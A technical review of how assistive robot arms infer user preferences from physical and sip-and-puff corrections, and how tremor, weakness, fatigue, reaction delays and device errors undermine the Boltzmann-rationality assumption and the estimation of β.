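The argument fails when λ differs between people. The weak push had a β̂ of 24 with λ = 1. If the same push is four times as hard for this user, λ should be 4 and β̂ is 6. A designer could instead measure effort as a share of the user's maximum strength. For someone a quarter as strong as the people in the calibration group, each newton is four times as large a share. Squaring that gives λ = 16, and β̂ falls to 1.5. The same push can look almost certainly deliberate or probably accidental depending on λ, which the robot cannot infer from the push.

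Measuring effort relative to strength is arguably fairer, since two pushes with the same slant then get the same β̂ if both people use the same share of their strength. But it makes this user worse off. With a β̂ of 1.5 and the original calibration curves, the weak push raises the weight on height by about 0.01, down from 0.045. The wrong λ had masked the effect of the slant, and with the right one the robot has as little confidence in this user's push as in anyone else's sideways push.

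Other roboticists do measure users' strength. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026), a robot that helps people move their own arms divides the user's corrective torque at a joint by the maximum voluntary torque they produced there during calibration. It also filters the signal to suppress brief impacts. A designer could scale the force of pushes on an assistive arm in a similar way. This would not help with sip-and-puff commands, because the effort of sipping or puffing has little to do with the force of the equivalent push.

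### Noise or a missing feature?

A push of 2 N down and 1 N sideways might come from someone with a tremor, or from someone with a steady hand who wants the cup lower and farther from their face. If the robot has no feature for distance from the face, it estimates a β̂ of 1.5 in both cases.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human behaviour, by which they mean the Boltzmann model itself. The 2018 paper likewise says that an inefficient push may mean the person wanted to correct something else, or possibly nothing. Attributing low β̂ to missing features was reasonable for the participants in their user study, where the method reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked the relevant feature. For someone with a severe tremor, however, the tremor is often the more likely cause of a low β̂.

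A robot can also be confident when it is wrong. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their bodies, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop. The robot's model included the laptop but not the person's body, so the robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. A correction can be just as ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui and colleagues suggest keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move the objects in a virtual scene instead. In one of their tests, with a cup next to the laptop, no model could learn from movements of the robot that only the laptop mattered, but one came close when it learned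 from movements of the laptop.

Estimating β̂ separately for each feature gives some protection against tremor. Bobu and colleagues did this because people tend to change several features by accident. Suppose the robot also tracks the cup's sideways distance from a laptop, and the tremor pushes the cup 1 N towards it. The smallest push that changes the distance this much is 1 N sideways, so the 2 N downward were unnecessary for that change, and β̂ for that feature is only about 0.4. For height it is still 1.5. The robot has limited confidence in both changes, but less in the accidental one. This works only while the intended part of the push is larger than the tremor. If the push is 0.5 N down and 1 N sideways, β̂ is 1.5 for height and 6 for distance from the laptop, so the robot has more confidence in the accidental change.

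In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot that finds β̂ below a threshold asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is absent, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. Four such movements by an expert were enough for simple features such as height. Non-experts gave ten per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, which some of them found frustrating. A user with tremor who only wanted the cup lower would get this request even though no feature was missing, because the tremor had lowered β̂, and would then have to guide the arm through the teaching movements with the same tremor.

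Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, recognise that people may show too little of a feature they care about because it is physically hard to demonstrate. Their robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of those. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this method recovered people's preferences better than random requests did. The robot still asks for more movement from someone who may find movement difficult. A spoken answer or a single switch press could settle a simple question, such as whether the user wanted the cup lower, with much less effort.

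### Discarding a correction

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot's response to a low β̂ should depend on the setting. When a person and a robot handle an object together, the robot might stop and ask for clarification. In "assistive applications", they write, it may be appropriate for the robot to dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. It would do so when the most likely β is below some threshold for every possible choice of weights. By "assistive" they mean a robot working close to a person who occasionally corrects it, and they do not discuss users with disabilities.

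A dismissed correction is more serious for a person with paralysis in all four limbs, who may have only the device whose commands the robot has just dismissed. For many other people it is a small nuisance, because they can push again, take the object out of the gripper or switch the robot off.

How often this happens depends on the kind of error. Suppose the threshold is 2. In the example of the smooth tremor, β̂ is above 2 about two-thirds of the time, so the robot learns from most attempts. The person with the limited device has a β̂ of 1.5 on every attempt at that strength, so the robot never learns. A user whose correction has no effect will naturally push harder, but this lowers β̂ further. The user would have to discover that the robot accepts a push at half the strength, which has a β̂ of 6. With the weighted update, the robot would have learned a little from every attempt, and three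 corrections would have raised the weight on height by more than one correction from the steady hand did.

Discarding a correction also loses information about when the user objected. Wang and Fitzgerald found that preferences inferred from the robot's behaviour before people stepped in predicted well when corrections would happen, while the corrected motions were especially useful for inferring people's goals. Even if the direction of a push is hard to interpret, its timing can still show that something had just gone wrong. Timing is weaker evidence for someone using a sip-and-puff device, because they may have needed several seconds to reach the right mode.

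Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, chose the opposite response to low confidence. Their robot helps a person steer an arm by blending its own commands with theirs. The person's share of the control is 1/β̂, so they have a quarter of the control when β̂ is 4 and steer alone when it is 1 or less. Eleven people tested this by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. When they wanted something the robot did not know about, they made smaller errors with less effort than with an assistant that assumed β = 1, which tended to pull them towards the wrong goal.

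This concerns steering, but the same principle could apply to corrections, and it at least keeps the user in charge. The drawback for people with severe impairments is that, as Zurek and colleagues concede, a very noisy user pursuing a familiar goal might look like someone attempting a new task. The robot would then withdraw its help just when the user's poor control makes it most necessary.

### Yielding without learning

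A robot with a spring-like arm can obey a correction without learning from it, because the arm gives way for as long as the user pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes shared-control systems like this, in which people can change the robot's current motion but not its long-term behaviour. The user can still keep the cup away from their face by holding the arm back, but someone with weak muscles may be able to do this for only a few seconds.

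With a sip-and-puff device, the arm moves only if the software passes the command on, because the user doesn't physically push it. If a single confidence test decides both whether the robot learns from a command and whether it carries the command out, a puff that fails the test has no effect. The two decisions therefore need separate rules. A mistaken update to the weights can spoil many future trips, so it makes sense for the robot to wait for more evidence before learning. But a command to stop or back away may be urgent, and a delay in carrying it out could hurt the user.

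*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general argument for leaning towards obedience. It shows that when a person is imperfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. It then examines how the first robot's performance degrades if it has the wrong features or misjudges the person's rationality, and suggests that robots should sometimes overrule orders but err on the side of obeying. A robot that mistakes a device limit for a missing feature has misjudged the person's rationality.

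Obeying immediately is also risky when the input device registers the wrong command. A robot that acts at once on a misread sip-and-puff command may tip the coffee its user was trying to lower. Carrying out doubtful commands slowly would give the user time to cancel them, as long as cancelling does not require a mode switch.

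## Experiments in which non-disabled people correct a robot arm

People who are able to push a robot arm need to push it less when it learns from their corrections. Losey and colleagues asked ten people aged 18 to 34 to correct a 7-joint arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. Each person worked with one robot that updated its weights after every push and another that used the usual spring-like control and did not learn. When the robot learned, people used less force and pushed for less time, and the robot did the task better (p < 0.0001 for each). They also found the learning robot less work to correct, but no easier to predict.

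People with weak muscles might benefit the most from having to push less. But this robot treated every push as equally reliable, and its users were young people with technical backgrounds. Bobu and colleagues tested whether estimating β̂ would help, again with people who could push a robot arm by hand. Neither research group reports whether any participant had a motor impairment.

### Testing β̂ on recorded pushes

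Bobu and colleagues collected calibration data from 12 people, who each pushed the arm once per run while it followed a fixed path. Participants were told to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The robot did not learn during these runs. The researchers computed β̂ afterwards from the recorded torques and joint angles, with and without the feature that each person was correcting.

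β̂ was significantly higher for well-explained corrections (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For poorly explained corrections it was close to zero, while for well-explained ones it varied widely, which Bobu and colleagues put down to differences in how well people corrected the arm. The recordings also confirmed that the robot needs some test of this kind. Poorly explained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned from them.

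A significant difference in averages does not show that the robot can reliably classify a single push. Whether a correction was well explained accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ (calculated from the F value as 9.91 / (9.91 + 521)). This figure probably understates how useful β̂ is, because the formula gives enormous values to nearly perfect pushes, and a few of these can dominate the variation. Still, the analysis pooled several hundred values from only 12 people, whereas a robot has to judge each person's pushes one at a time.

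In a related test, a different group of 12 people guided the arm through whole motions that were meant to keep the cup away from a laptop. The robot's model explained ten people's demonstrations with high confidence, but the other two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. For one good demonstration, the most probable β was 100, the highest value the robot considered. For all 12 together, it was about 1, and Bobu and colleagues attribute the drop to the two poor demonstrations. The test used demonstrations instead of corrections, but a similar drop could occur when a designer fits β* to someone who usually moves well but has an occasional involuntary jerk. A few bad trials could then make that person look unreliable on all of them.

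The same group's demonstrations of keeping the cup near the table also produced low confidence, this time because of how the robot defined a good motion. Its height feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best motion was to drop the cup to table level at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which felt more natural, and the robot treated this as noise. It identified the right feature clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations. Someone who can only lower the arm slowly would look noisier still, even if the motion was exactly what they wanted.

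### Learning with an estimated β

For the live test, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus. Ten had technical backgrounds. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had a feature for the problem in only one task of each pair, so its features explained people's corrections well in that task but poorly in the other. The researchers first showed each person the robot's planned path and the path they should teach it. Each person then did all four tasks with a robot that learned fully from every push and with one that estimated β̂, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

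Bobu and colleagues measured regret, defined as the gap between the features of the robot's actual motion and those of the desired one. Estimating β lowered regret when corrections were poorly explained (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when they were well explained (p = 0.9991).

They also measured the total distance that the weights travelled during learning, which is longer when the robot learns something wrong and has to unlearn it. Estimating β shortened this distance for poorly explained corrections (p = 0.0025) but not significantly for well-explained ones (p = 0.1584). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly.

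The benefit was therefore mostly that the robot avoided learning the wrong thing. It still could not learn about a feature it did not have. This protection may also have had a small drawback, since a non-significant difference among 12 people does not rule one out.

The main limitation for users with motor impairments is that the robot's standard for a well-explained correction came from the 12 people in the recorded study, who had pushed an arm in the same kind of task and corrected the same features. The live test shows that their calibration data can carry over to similar people, but it cannot show that the data would suit someone whose deliberate pushes always waste effort. The result with a p-value of 0.9991 is the least likely to hold for such a user, because it depends on deliberate pushes looking efficient.

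Both groups' experiments also relied on touch. Bobu and colleagues describe how a person pushes, feels the arm change course once the robot has replanned, and stops. Losey and colleagues kept the arm slightly resistant during a push, because without that feedback people cannot easily tell where the robot is heading or whether it needs more correction. A person using a sip-and-puff device has to judge this by eye. They might therefore correct for too long or stop too soon, and a robot could mistake this for poor motor control.

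The keyboard test by Zurek and colleagues offers some evidence that situational confidence can work without physical pushing, but it concerned steering, not corrections.

### Changing one weight at a time

Lowering β shortens each step but does not change its direction, so it does not help against an error that recurs in every push. Suppose a user wants the weight on height to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Each push lowers the height feature by 0.5 but also pulls the cup towards the user, which changes the feature for distance from the body by 0.3. With α = 0.4 and full updates, each push raises the weight on height by 0.2 and moves the weight on distance by 0.12 in the wrong direction. After two pushes, the weight on height is right and the weight on distance is off by 0.24. If a lower β halves each step, the user needs four pushes, and the weight on distance is still off by 0.24.

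Smaller steps help more when the accidental part of each push is random. If it is equally likely to move the cup towards the body or away from it, some of the errors cancel out. Four half-steps then leave a typical error about 30% smaller than two full steps, although the user has to push twice as many times. Lowering β can therefore reduce the effect of a shake that varies from push to push, but not the effect of a hand that always pulls the same way.

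Losey and colleagues' one-at-a-time rule instead alters the direction of the step by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. The robot first scales its features to make them comparable. In the example, the weight on height rises by the full 0.2 and the weight on distance does not change.

They first tested the rule of updating one weight at a time on a simulated teacher who wanted a cup carried closer to the table. The robot was a single point moving in two dimensions. The teacher's pushes varied randomly around the ideal correction and tended to pull the cup towards the teacher's body. When the robot updated all its weights at once, the teacher had to correct it during 5.24 timesteps on average, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned about distance from the body. When it updated one weight at a time, the average fell to 3.56, about a third less. With a teacher who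 made perfect corrections, the two rules performed identically.

Losey and colleagues then compared the rules by having 12 people aged 18 to 30 correct a real 7-joint arm. The robot's weight on height was wrong in both tasks, and in one of them its weight on the angle of the cup was wrong too. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using.

| Measure | One-at-a-time rule when only height was wrong | One-at-a-time rule when height and angle were wrong |
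|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in the cup's height | Larger | Smaller |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-at-a-time rule (p < 0.01). However, the reduction in effort seen in simulation, which is the result that matters most for someone who tires quickly, did not appear with real people.

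The larger height error in the simpler task is also a reason for caution. It may have occurred because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height that the person wanted. Losey and colleagues leave open which rule is better when only one weight is wrong.

Tremor and weakness together would make this error more common. If a weak push lowers the height feature by 0.2 while a shake changes the distance feature by 0.3, the rule updates only the distance weight. Updating every weight would at least have moved the height weight in the right direction. The rule is therefore most useful when the user can make the intended change larger than the accidental ones.

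### When people step in

Most methods for learning from corrections use only the direction and size of a push. Researchers have recently begun to study its timing too, but relying on timing could be a problem for users who need longer to act.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and could grab the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. Its movements were efficient, exaggerated to make its goal obvious (legible motion), or misleading about where it was going.

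People were stricter with the more competent robot. When its movements were legible, they corrected it after 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.8 seconds for the less competent one. They left 3% of the more competent robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 11% of the less competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the trials in which the more competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the less competent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

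These results give some reason to doubt that β is a stable trait of the user. A β* fitted while the robot still makes many mistakes may no longer suit the same user once the robot has improved. However, Wang and colleagues did not fit β, and different people worked with each robot, so the study does not show how one person's β would change.

With efficient or legible motion, people stepped in when between 4% and 16% of the robot's path remained, which is roughly 0.7 to 2.6 seconds at a steady speed. Someone who needed three seconds to reach the arm or change modes would usually be too late, and the robot might treat the missing correction as approval. The study could not have revealed this problem, because participants had to be able to stand for up to an hour.

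Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption, built into the effort weight λ, that people trade precision against effort. More effortful corrections were indeed more precise, but the correlation was weak, and weaker still when an incompetent robot moved legibly. They measured effort by adding up the torque over the whole correction. Holding the same push for twice as long therefore doubles the measured effort, which would be misleading for slow users. However, the measure has an advantage for users with tremor, because back-and-forth torques largely cancel out.

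### Using the timing of a correction

Two later papers analysed data from the same experimental set-up, but both report 120 participants, while the 2025 paper reports 60. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a neural network to predict when people would step in, using seven measurements of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal and how consistent its velocity was. They compared this network with one that used only the efficiency of the path, to represent the usual Boltzmann assumption.

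The network with seven measurements consistently predicted corrections better. Even for people who can easily reach the arm, a single measure of how good the motion is does not seem to capture everything that makes them intervene. But the comparison does not test β directly, because a network with more inputs has an advantage anyway.

They then tried to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. When the inference used only where the person grabbed the arm and how they first moved it, adding the timing improved the estimate for corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, but made it worse once the analysis included the latest corrections. Timing also did not help when the inference could use where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the intended hole.

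The timing signal would probably be unreliable with a long or variable delay. The method looks up how likely a correction was within a 1.2-second window around the moment the person intervened, and it gives timing four times the weight of the spatial information. If a user needs three seconds to act, the robot will attribute the correction to the wrong part of its motion. A designer could subtract a constant delay, but with sip-and-puff the delay depends on which mode the device is in. The initial velocity is also a poor guide if weakness makes the first movement small and tremor determines its direction. The point of release should be more reliable if the person can bring the arm all the way to where they want it, because it does not depend on how long they took.

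Wang and Fitzgerald used only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's planned motion. One of their methods compares the corrected motion with the rest of the planned motion, after dividing each into 30 steps regardless of how long it lasted. A two-second correction and a ten-second correction along the same path therefore give the robot the same information. This suits the method to slow movement, although someone who always reacts late might make few corrections before the 90% cut-off.

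Their other main method assumes that the robot's behaviour looked worse at each successive moment before the correction. A delayed correction could make that assumption false. If the cup passes over a laptop and clears it two seconds before the user manages to intervene, then at ten readings per second the robot would get about 20 comparisons implying that moving away from the laptop made things worse. Among people who could react promptly, the method predicted the time until a correction to within about 0.9 seconds on average. It worked about as well for participants who were not in the training data, but they came from the same study and could grab the arm just as freely.

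Wang and Fitzgerald's results also raise doubts about the weighted sum of features, θᵀΦ, that the simpler correction models use. They scored each guess about the person's goal by its mismatch with a target distribution centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. For the step-by-step comparison of corrected and planned motions, the average mismatch was 1.57 with a weighted sum and 0.07 with a small neural network. Some of the apparent noise in people's corrections may therefore come from a cost formula that is too simple. A designer who fitted β with such a formula could attribute the formula's errors to the user's impairment.

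Both analyses used recordings. The robot followed a fixed plan throughout data collection, although participants believed it was learning from them. Neither paper shows that using this information would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### Correcting without a deadline

The problem of delay largely disappears if the robot waits, as it does while people edit Ngui and colleagues' virtual scene. The person doesn't have to catch a moving arm, so slowness does not make the correction less informative. The person can also change an object's properties, for instance by swapping an empty cup for a full one. An interface could offer this as a menu choice to someone who operates a single switch.

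Users have not yet tested this. Ngui and colleagues made all the example edits themselves and plan to study how other people choose between moving the robot and changing the scene. Tremor could still be a problem, because the method they build on assumes that the unwanted feature gets steadily weaker along the recorded movement. If a shaking hand briefly moved the virtual laptop back towards the robot, the recording would contain steps that contradict what the user meant. The robot could avoid this by using only the laptop's starting and final positions.

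## What measurements of tremor, weakness and device errors say about a single β

The Boltzmann model describes what kinds of errors people make as well as how often they make them. Rehabilitation and motor-control researchers have measured the errors that people with impairments make when they point at targets, trace lines or steer with a joystick. The researchers often knew what movement each person intended, so they could measure the errors directly, although they were not studying corrections to robot arms.

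### What the model predicts

Let u* be the best correction a user could make. Close to u*, almost any smooth cost has the shape of a bowl:

cost(u) ≈ cost(u*) + ½(u − u*)ᵀH(u − u*)

The curvature H is a matrix that describes how steeply the cost rises in each direction. Substituting this cost into the Boltzmann rule gives

P(u) ∝ exp(−(β/2)(u − u*)ᵀH(u − u*))

This is a Gaussian centred on u* with covariance (βH)⁻¹, which describes how widely the errors scatter in each direction. Along a single direction, the standard deviation is 1/√(βH).

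Suppose H is 4 for vertical errors and 1 for sideways errors, because the height of the cup matters more to the user than its sideways position. At β = 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 N vertically and 1 N sideways. Raising β to 4 halves both standard deviations and lowering it to 0.25 doubles both, but the sideways one is always twice the vertical one.

The model therefore makes four predictions. Corrections should centre on the best one, so pushes that are too strong should be as common as pushes that are too weak. The shape of the scatter should depend only on the task, with large errors where they affect the task little. The error in one correction should be independent of the error in the next. Because an exponential never reaches zero, the user should occasionally make every correction in the choice set, however bad. β controls only the size of the errors and is inversely proportional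 to the square of that size, so if a user's errors double, β falls to a quarter.

### Pointing and pushing without an impairment

The model describes some ordinary movements well. In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) asked ten people with no reported impairments to move a handle to one of four overlapping targets. Each person had a limited time to react and then 300 milliseconds to move. The endpoints formed a roughly Gaussian cloud centred near the middle of the target. People were less precise when they had less time to plan, and they generally came close to the best performance the theory allows for someone with limited capacity to process information.

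But in this work β describes only the choice of where to aim. Schach and colleagues assume that a person first chooses a point using a Boltzmann-type rule, and that noise in the muscles and nerves then carries the hand away from it. If H = 1 and β = 4, the choice contributes a variance of 0.25. If the movement adds another 0.75, the total variance is 1, and a designer who fits a single β to the endpoints gets 1 instead of 4. Even if the person had unlimited time to plan, the fitted β would not rise above 1/0.75, or about 1.3. Similarly, thinking longer about a correction does not steady the hand of a user with a tremor.

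The two models also differ at β = 0, where the person acts at random under the simple Boltzmann rule but falls back on a habit formed before seeing the target in Schach and colleagues' version. When some targets were more likely than others, people moved more precisely towards the likely ones. Similarly, a user who nearly always corrects the height of the cup might drift downwards when making a hurried sideways correction.

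*Human Variability in Human-Robot Locomotion* (Kille, Panchea and Hohmann, 2025) also supports the prediction about shape. In the study, 21 people walked behind a motorised wheelchair and pushed it to a goal, and their movements varied between attempts in a pattern that depended on the task. This agrees with an established theory that people keep errors small where they would affect the goal and tolerate them elsewhere, as a covariance of (βH)⁻¹ also implies.

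Kille and colleagues also point to older evidence that motor noise grows with the strength of the command to the muscles, which a fixed β leaves out. If the standard deviation is 10% of the force, it is 0.1 N for a 1 N push and 0.3 N for a 3 N push. The β that fits the same person would then be nine times lower for the stronger push.

### Tremor

Everyone's hands shake a little, at 8 to 12 cycles per second (Hz) and with an amplitude of about 0.05 millimetres, according to *Estimation of Physiological Tremor from Accelerometers for Real-Time Applications*. This ordinary tremor is far too small to matter when pushing a robot arm. Tremor caused by disease is larger and usually slower. In Parkinson's disease, the tremor of a resting limb has a frequency of 3 to 7 Hz. *Intention tremor and deficits of sensory feedback control in multiple sclerosis* (Heenan, Scheidt and colleagues, 2014) reports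 frequencies of about 2.4 to 5 Hz in eight people with multiple sclerosis, whose tremor appeared when they moved towards a target.

A tremor caused by disease has a nearly constant frequency in any one person, so the error at one instant helps to predict the error a moment later. With a tremor of 5 Hz, a robot that reads the push every 0.2 seconds gets the same error every time. If it treats ten such readings as independent, it assigns far too high a probability to a sideways push that the user never intended. Treating separate corrections as independent is less of a problem. If the frequency drifts by only 0.1 Hz, the tremor is half a cycle out of step after five seconds, so its direction during one correction does little to predict its direction during the next.

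The scatter also has the wrong shape. A smooth shake spends most of its time near the two ends of its swing, whereas a Gaussian puts most errors near the middle. A shake that swings 1 N to either side has a standard deviation of about 0.7 N. A Gaussian with that standard deviation would put 16% of the errors beyond 1 N, which this shake never exceeds. The direction of the shake depends on which joints are trembling, even if errors in that direction seriously disrupt the task.

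### Filtering a tremor

The regularity of tremor violates the model, but it also makes many tremors easy to remove. Averaging a push over half a second leaves at most 13% of the amplitude of a 5 Hz shake. If the shake were the user's only source of error, averaging would raise β about sixtyfold. It also adds a delay of about a quarter of a second, which is tolerable for most corrections to a slowly moving arm.

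Engineers often separate voluntary movement from tremor by frequency. *Viscous damping of tremor using a wearable robot* treats movement below 3 Hz as voluntary and movement above it as tremor from Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a disorder in which shaking is the main symptom. In *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, a commercial wheelchair system that read the joystick 50 times a second was fast enough to measure an artificial tremor in the typical frequency range. *Technical Validation of a Multimodal Cognitive—Haptic Sudoku Platform Under Simulated Tremor Conditions* describes a real-time filter for the force a hand applies to a device, which is closer to a push on a robot arm than a joystick reading is. The filter targets a 6 Hz tremor that the researchers produced by electrical stimulation, so it has not yet been tested on the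 less regular tremors of patients.

Some treatments act on the arm itself. The review *Non-invasive Central and Peripheral Stimulation* describes an experiment in which Javidan and colleagues detected the tremor and stimulated the opposing muscle, timed to cancel it. The tremor's amplitude fell by 73% in three people with essential tremor, 62% in four with Parkinson's disease and 38% in six with multiple sclerosis. If tremor were their only error, β would rise about 14-fold, 7-fold and 2.6-fold. A β fitted without the treatment would be much too low once the user switched it on, and a fitted β would also become inaccurate whenever the robot's designer changed the filter.

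Cerebral palsy is harder to deal with because voluntary and involuntary movements can overlap in frequency. *A Robust Kalman Algorithm to Facilitate Human-Computer Interaction* (Raya, Rocon and colleagues, 2012) reports this overlap in four people with severe cerebral palsy who moved a cursor by turning their heads, each reaching 75 targets over a week. One participant had athetosis, a form of continual involuntary movement, and this person's cursor movements were strongest at about 1 to 1.6 Hz. Averaging over half a second can leave almost two-thirds of a 1 Hz movement, and a much longer average would start to erase the movement the user intended.

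These participants also repeatedly overshot and undershot. They averaged between 8 and 14 sub-movements on the way to each target, compared with 1.4 for people without disabilities. Raya and colleagues compared everyone's movement times with Fitts's law, which predicts that movement time grows with the logarithm of the target's distance divided by its width. The law accounted for about 83% of the variation in timing among people without disabilities, but only 32% for the participant with athetosis and 50% to 75% for the others.

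Raya and colleagues therefore built a filter that predicts where a steady movement is heading and gives less weight to sudden departures from it. When three of the participants tested it, the average time to select a target fell from 109 seconds to 8.7 for the participant with athetosis, from 44 to 18 for another and from 43 to 17 for the third. All three had struggled with other devices, and two had been unable to control a computer at all.

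The filter works because it uses more information about the user than the size of their errors. It treats long, steady movements as intended and abrupt ones as unintended. This suits pointing better than correcting a robot arm, because someone who suddenly sees the cup heading for a laptop may make an abrupt movement on purpose, and the filter would weaken it.

### Slow feedback

The people with multiple sclerosis had difficulties besides tremor. Heenan and colleagues asked them and eight people without the disease to hold a handle and keep a cursor on target while a computer disturbed it. The participants with multiple sclerosis took markedly longer to respond to what they saw, and they had not adapted their movements to the delay.

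When a person corrects a moving arm late, the error always falls in the same direction, so the errors do not centre on the best correction. If the arm is lowering a cup at 10 centimetres a second and the user responds 0.2 seconds late, the cup stops 2 centimetres too low.

Heenan and colleagues fitted a model of movement to each participant, with separate values for delays, motor noise and the person's internal estimate of how their arm moves. The model accurately predicted the reaching movements of people without multiple sclerosis. Participants with the disease moved more slowly than their models predicted but ended closer to the target, which suggests that they were giving up speed for accuracy. A β fitted only to where such a person's movements end could therefore be quite high, even if the robot arm finished its task before the person completed each correction.

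### Weakness and fatigue

The people in Heenan and colleagues' study had almost normal arm strength, so tremor can be severe without much weakness. Weakness can also be severe without much tremor, and it produces a different pattern of errors.

Suppose the best push is 1 N but the user can manage only about 0.6 N, with a scatter of 0.1 N, so their pushes consistently fall about 0.4 N short. If H is 1, the scatter alone would correspond to a β of 100, but a designer who assumes that the pushes centre on 1 N gets a β of about 6. That model matches the average size of the errors, but it predicts that half of the user's pushes will be stronger than 1 N, when almost none are.

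An effort weight λ could fix this in some cases by making a smaller push the best choice. But a user at the limit of their strength cannot push harder when more is at stake, as a user saving effort would. A designer could tell the two apart during calibration by asking for both small and large corrections.

Low muscle tone can also bias errors in one direction. Two of Raya and colleagues' participants had low muscle tone that made their heads drop forward, and they had particular trouble controlling nodding movements. If such a person corrected a robot arm through a head-worn sensor, the arm would receive many downward commands caused by gravity.

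Thompson, Loke and Argall (2022), in *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation*, measured which commands people could produce at all. Three stroke survivors and three people with spinal cord injuries used a 3-axis joystick to control a dot on a screen, tilting it to move the dot and twisting it to change the dot's size. They had to match each target and hold still for two seconds. Four of them matched at least 98% of the 119 targets reported. One of the other two people could not match 10 targets and the other could not match 14. One of these two people also twisted the joystick more readily in one direction than in the other.

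Someone who failed to hold still might have been able to produce the command briefly, so the test does not separate limited range from unsteadiness. Either problem would make a sustained correction impossible. Lowering β does not solve this, just as it does not for the user who was too weak for the firm push. At any β above 0, the robot still treats the best correction as the most likely one, even if the user cannot produce it.

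Thompson and colleagues then stretched the region each person could reach to cover the joystick's full range, and added some smoothing. The participant who had missed 14 targets could now reach 12 of them and lost only one that had been reachable before. The other participant with a limited range gained 10 targets and lost 10. A third, who had reached nearly every target, lost seven, perhaps because the software had wrongly discarded some deliberate movements as unsteady. Even a map of what each person can reach is therefore easy to get wrong, but it at least describes the right problem, which is limited range.

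Fatigue changes all of this during use. Thompson and colleagues recruited eight people, but one could not move the arm enough to do the task, and another became so tired that the rests grew too long to continue. The remaining six could rest after every 25 targets and needed two or three sessions to finish. When a person tires, an unusually weak push is a sign that the next one will also be weak, so the errors are no longer independent.

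### Errors from the device

Even people without motor impairments make many errors with these devices. In *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ten such people watched prerecorded movements of a powered wheelchair and a robot arm. For each movement, they said aloud which command they would use and then gave it, so the researchers could compare the stated command with what the device registered.

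Across the joystick, head array and sip-and-puff, the most common errors were incorrect activations and pauses before or after a command. In an incorrect activation, the command went the wrong way or an unintended signal was at least as strong as the intended one. Such errors were more common with sip-and-puff. With the head array, people often failed to activate one of the switches they wanted, probably because a poorly positioned headrest made it hard to press two at once.

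*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) lists several causes of unintended sip-and-puff commands: the use of breath for both movement and mode changes, difficulty regulating breath, fatigue, stress, and saliva collecting in the straw. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how bad the mistake would be for the user, but none of these causes depends on that.

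Suppose a user wants to lower the cup with a soft sip. In the set-up described earlier, a hard sip and a hard puff would both change the mode and delay the user by about the same amount. The Boltzmann model therefore makes these errors equally likely at every β. In practice, the user can easily sip slightly too hard, but a hard puff would require blowing instead of sucking. The model would need a separate probability for each error to represent this difference.

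The devices also limit what a robot can learn from a command that the user gives perfectly. Barsoum and colleagues trained several machine-learning algorithms to identify which of 12 arm movements a person had been watching from the command they gave. Nine algorithms averaged more than 95% accuracy with a joystick, but none did with sip-and-puff, where accuracy was below 60% for three of the ten people. Sip-and-puff offers so few distinct signals that people had used similar breaths for different movements. Explaining this confusion with a low β would wrongly attribute it to carelessness rather than to the shortage of commands.

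Devices also affect how far people overshoot. Williams and Kirsch (2015), in *Evaluation of head orientation and neck muscle EMG signals*, compared three ways for eight people to direct a robot arm in three dimensions. Overshoot averaged 74% with a joystick, 127% with head orientation and 119% with electrical signals from muscles of the head and neck. Average reaction times ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 seconds. People tended to command one dimension at a time, which would stretch their errors along the axes of the device even if diagonal errors did less harm to the task.

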